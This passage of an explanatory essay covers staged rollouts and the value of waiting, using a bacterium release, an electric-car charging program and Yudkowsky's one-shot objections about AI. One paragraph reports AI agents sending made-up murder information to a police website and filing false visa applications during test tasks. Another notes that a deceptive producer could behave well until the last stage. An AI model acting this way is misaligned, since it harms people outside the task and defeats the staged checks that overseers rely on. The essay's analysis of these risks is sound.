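The quasi-option value is 36 − 6, or £30 million. Releasing now looks better than never releasing, but waiting for the trial is worth £26 million more. Waiting is better even if the trial is poor, as long as it never gives a false alarm about a harmless bacterium and has more than about a 13 per cent chance of detecting a harmful one.

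If the region could remove the bacterium after a year, with the damage and clean-up costing £15 million, releasing it now would be worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 15, or £37 million, slightly more than waiting. So the case for delay depends on the release being irreversible as well as on the risk of harm.

Sometimes the effects of waiting can't be undone. A patient with a few months to live can't wait for a two-year trial, and a species may die out while people study a plan to save it. An operator in that position has to compare acting with waiting when she can't undo either.

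### When a small trial misleads

Some faults appear only at full scale. Suppose electricity is cheapest at 1 a.m., so the charging program starts every car then. If each charger draws 7 kilowatts, the 1,000 homes in the first stage draw 7 megawatts and the 10,000 homes in the second stage draw 70 megawatts, which the grid handles easily. With 100,000 homes, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station, and may cause a blackout.

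The company could reduce this risk by choosing where to release the program as well as how many homes get it. Releasing it to every home in one small town would show whether local cables can cope, which a release to a random 1 per cent of homes across the country wouldn't. The company would still have to calculate or simulate the effect on the national grid. If an engineer sees 70 megawatts at the 10 per cent stage and knows that all the cars start charging at the same time, she can multiply by ten to estimate the load at full release.

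The two groups can also affect each other. If cars on the new program lower the voltage on a street, chargers on the old program may fail there too. Both groups then get worse together, and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore recommends fixed limits as well, such as a maximum number of failures in any group.

Another danger is that the company comes to depend on the new program so gradually that nobody notices at any stage. Each month without trouble gives the company a reason to rely on it a little more. After two years, the company has retired the old program, its engineers have forgotten how to plan charging by hand, and customers have bought cars that only the new program can handle. Each step was reasonable, but the company can no longer go back. To prevent this, it could run the old program one night a month and fix anything that fails, even if the new program is working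 perfectly.

Isolation can also fail. According to Observator News, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent made-up information about an unsolved murder to a US police website while doing test tasks. The Insider adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 false, incomplete visa applications through a US government site. An operator should therefore check that a copy is isolated before trying anything in it that would be harmful outside.

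### Does staging replace understanding?

Many software engineers think you don't need to understand a program if you can release it gradually and reverse the release quickly. For example, if CrowdStrike had released its faulty update in stages, its engineers could have seen a few thousand machines crash and withdrawn the update without knowing about the twenty-first piece of information.

But staging works only if the stages are large and long enough and somebody watches the right things. In the charging program, the company had to know about the log to choose a stage longer than 60 days, and it had to know about the common starting time to expect a problem at full scale. As with molecules, an operator doesn't have to know how the output works, but she still has to know how the system it affects can fail. A deceptive producer could also behave well until the last stage ended.

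Yudkowsky makes a stronger objection in his list on MIRI's website. He argues that people get only one try, which would mean that the most consequential acts allow no trial run. He accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker AI systems first. But a staged rollout gives the same program to more and more people, whereas moving from a weak AI system to a strong one changes the system being tested. He expects some problems to appear only in the stronger system, and others to return after they seemed fixed (point 12). People could try to produce such problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict which ones to look for (point 13).

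He also thinks some acts can't be tried on a small scale first. To show how powerful a pivotal act would have to be, he gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, though he doesn't recommend it. He says nobody could practise this a thousand times, because people would notice (point 11).

Yudkowsky seems right about acts that are just as irreversible on a small scale. Releasing a litre of a self-spreading bacterium may be no safer than releasing a tonne. But some acts with enormous consequences can be tried on a small scale first. Researchers can test a vaccine that may save millions of lives on a few dozen people, and a country can change how it runs its power grid one region at a time. So an act's importance is a poor guide to whether an operator can stage it. She has to ask whether a small version would do only a small amount of harm, and whether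 that harm would show before she had to decide about the rest.

If it wouldn't, she can still wait and try to learn more another way. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, waiting could be very valuable. Yudkowsky doubts that people will be able to wait long, because he expects five more groups to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first (point 4). If any of them can take the final step alone, an operator who waits keeps the choice open only as long as the others wait too.
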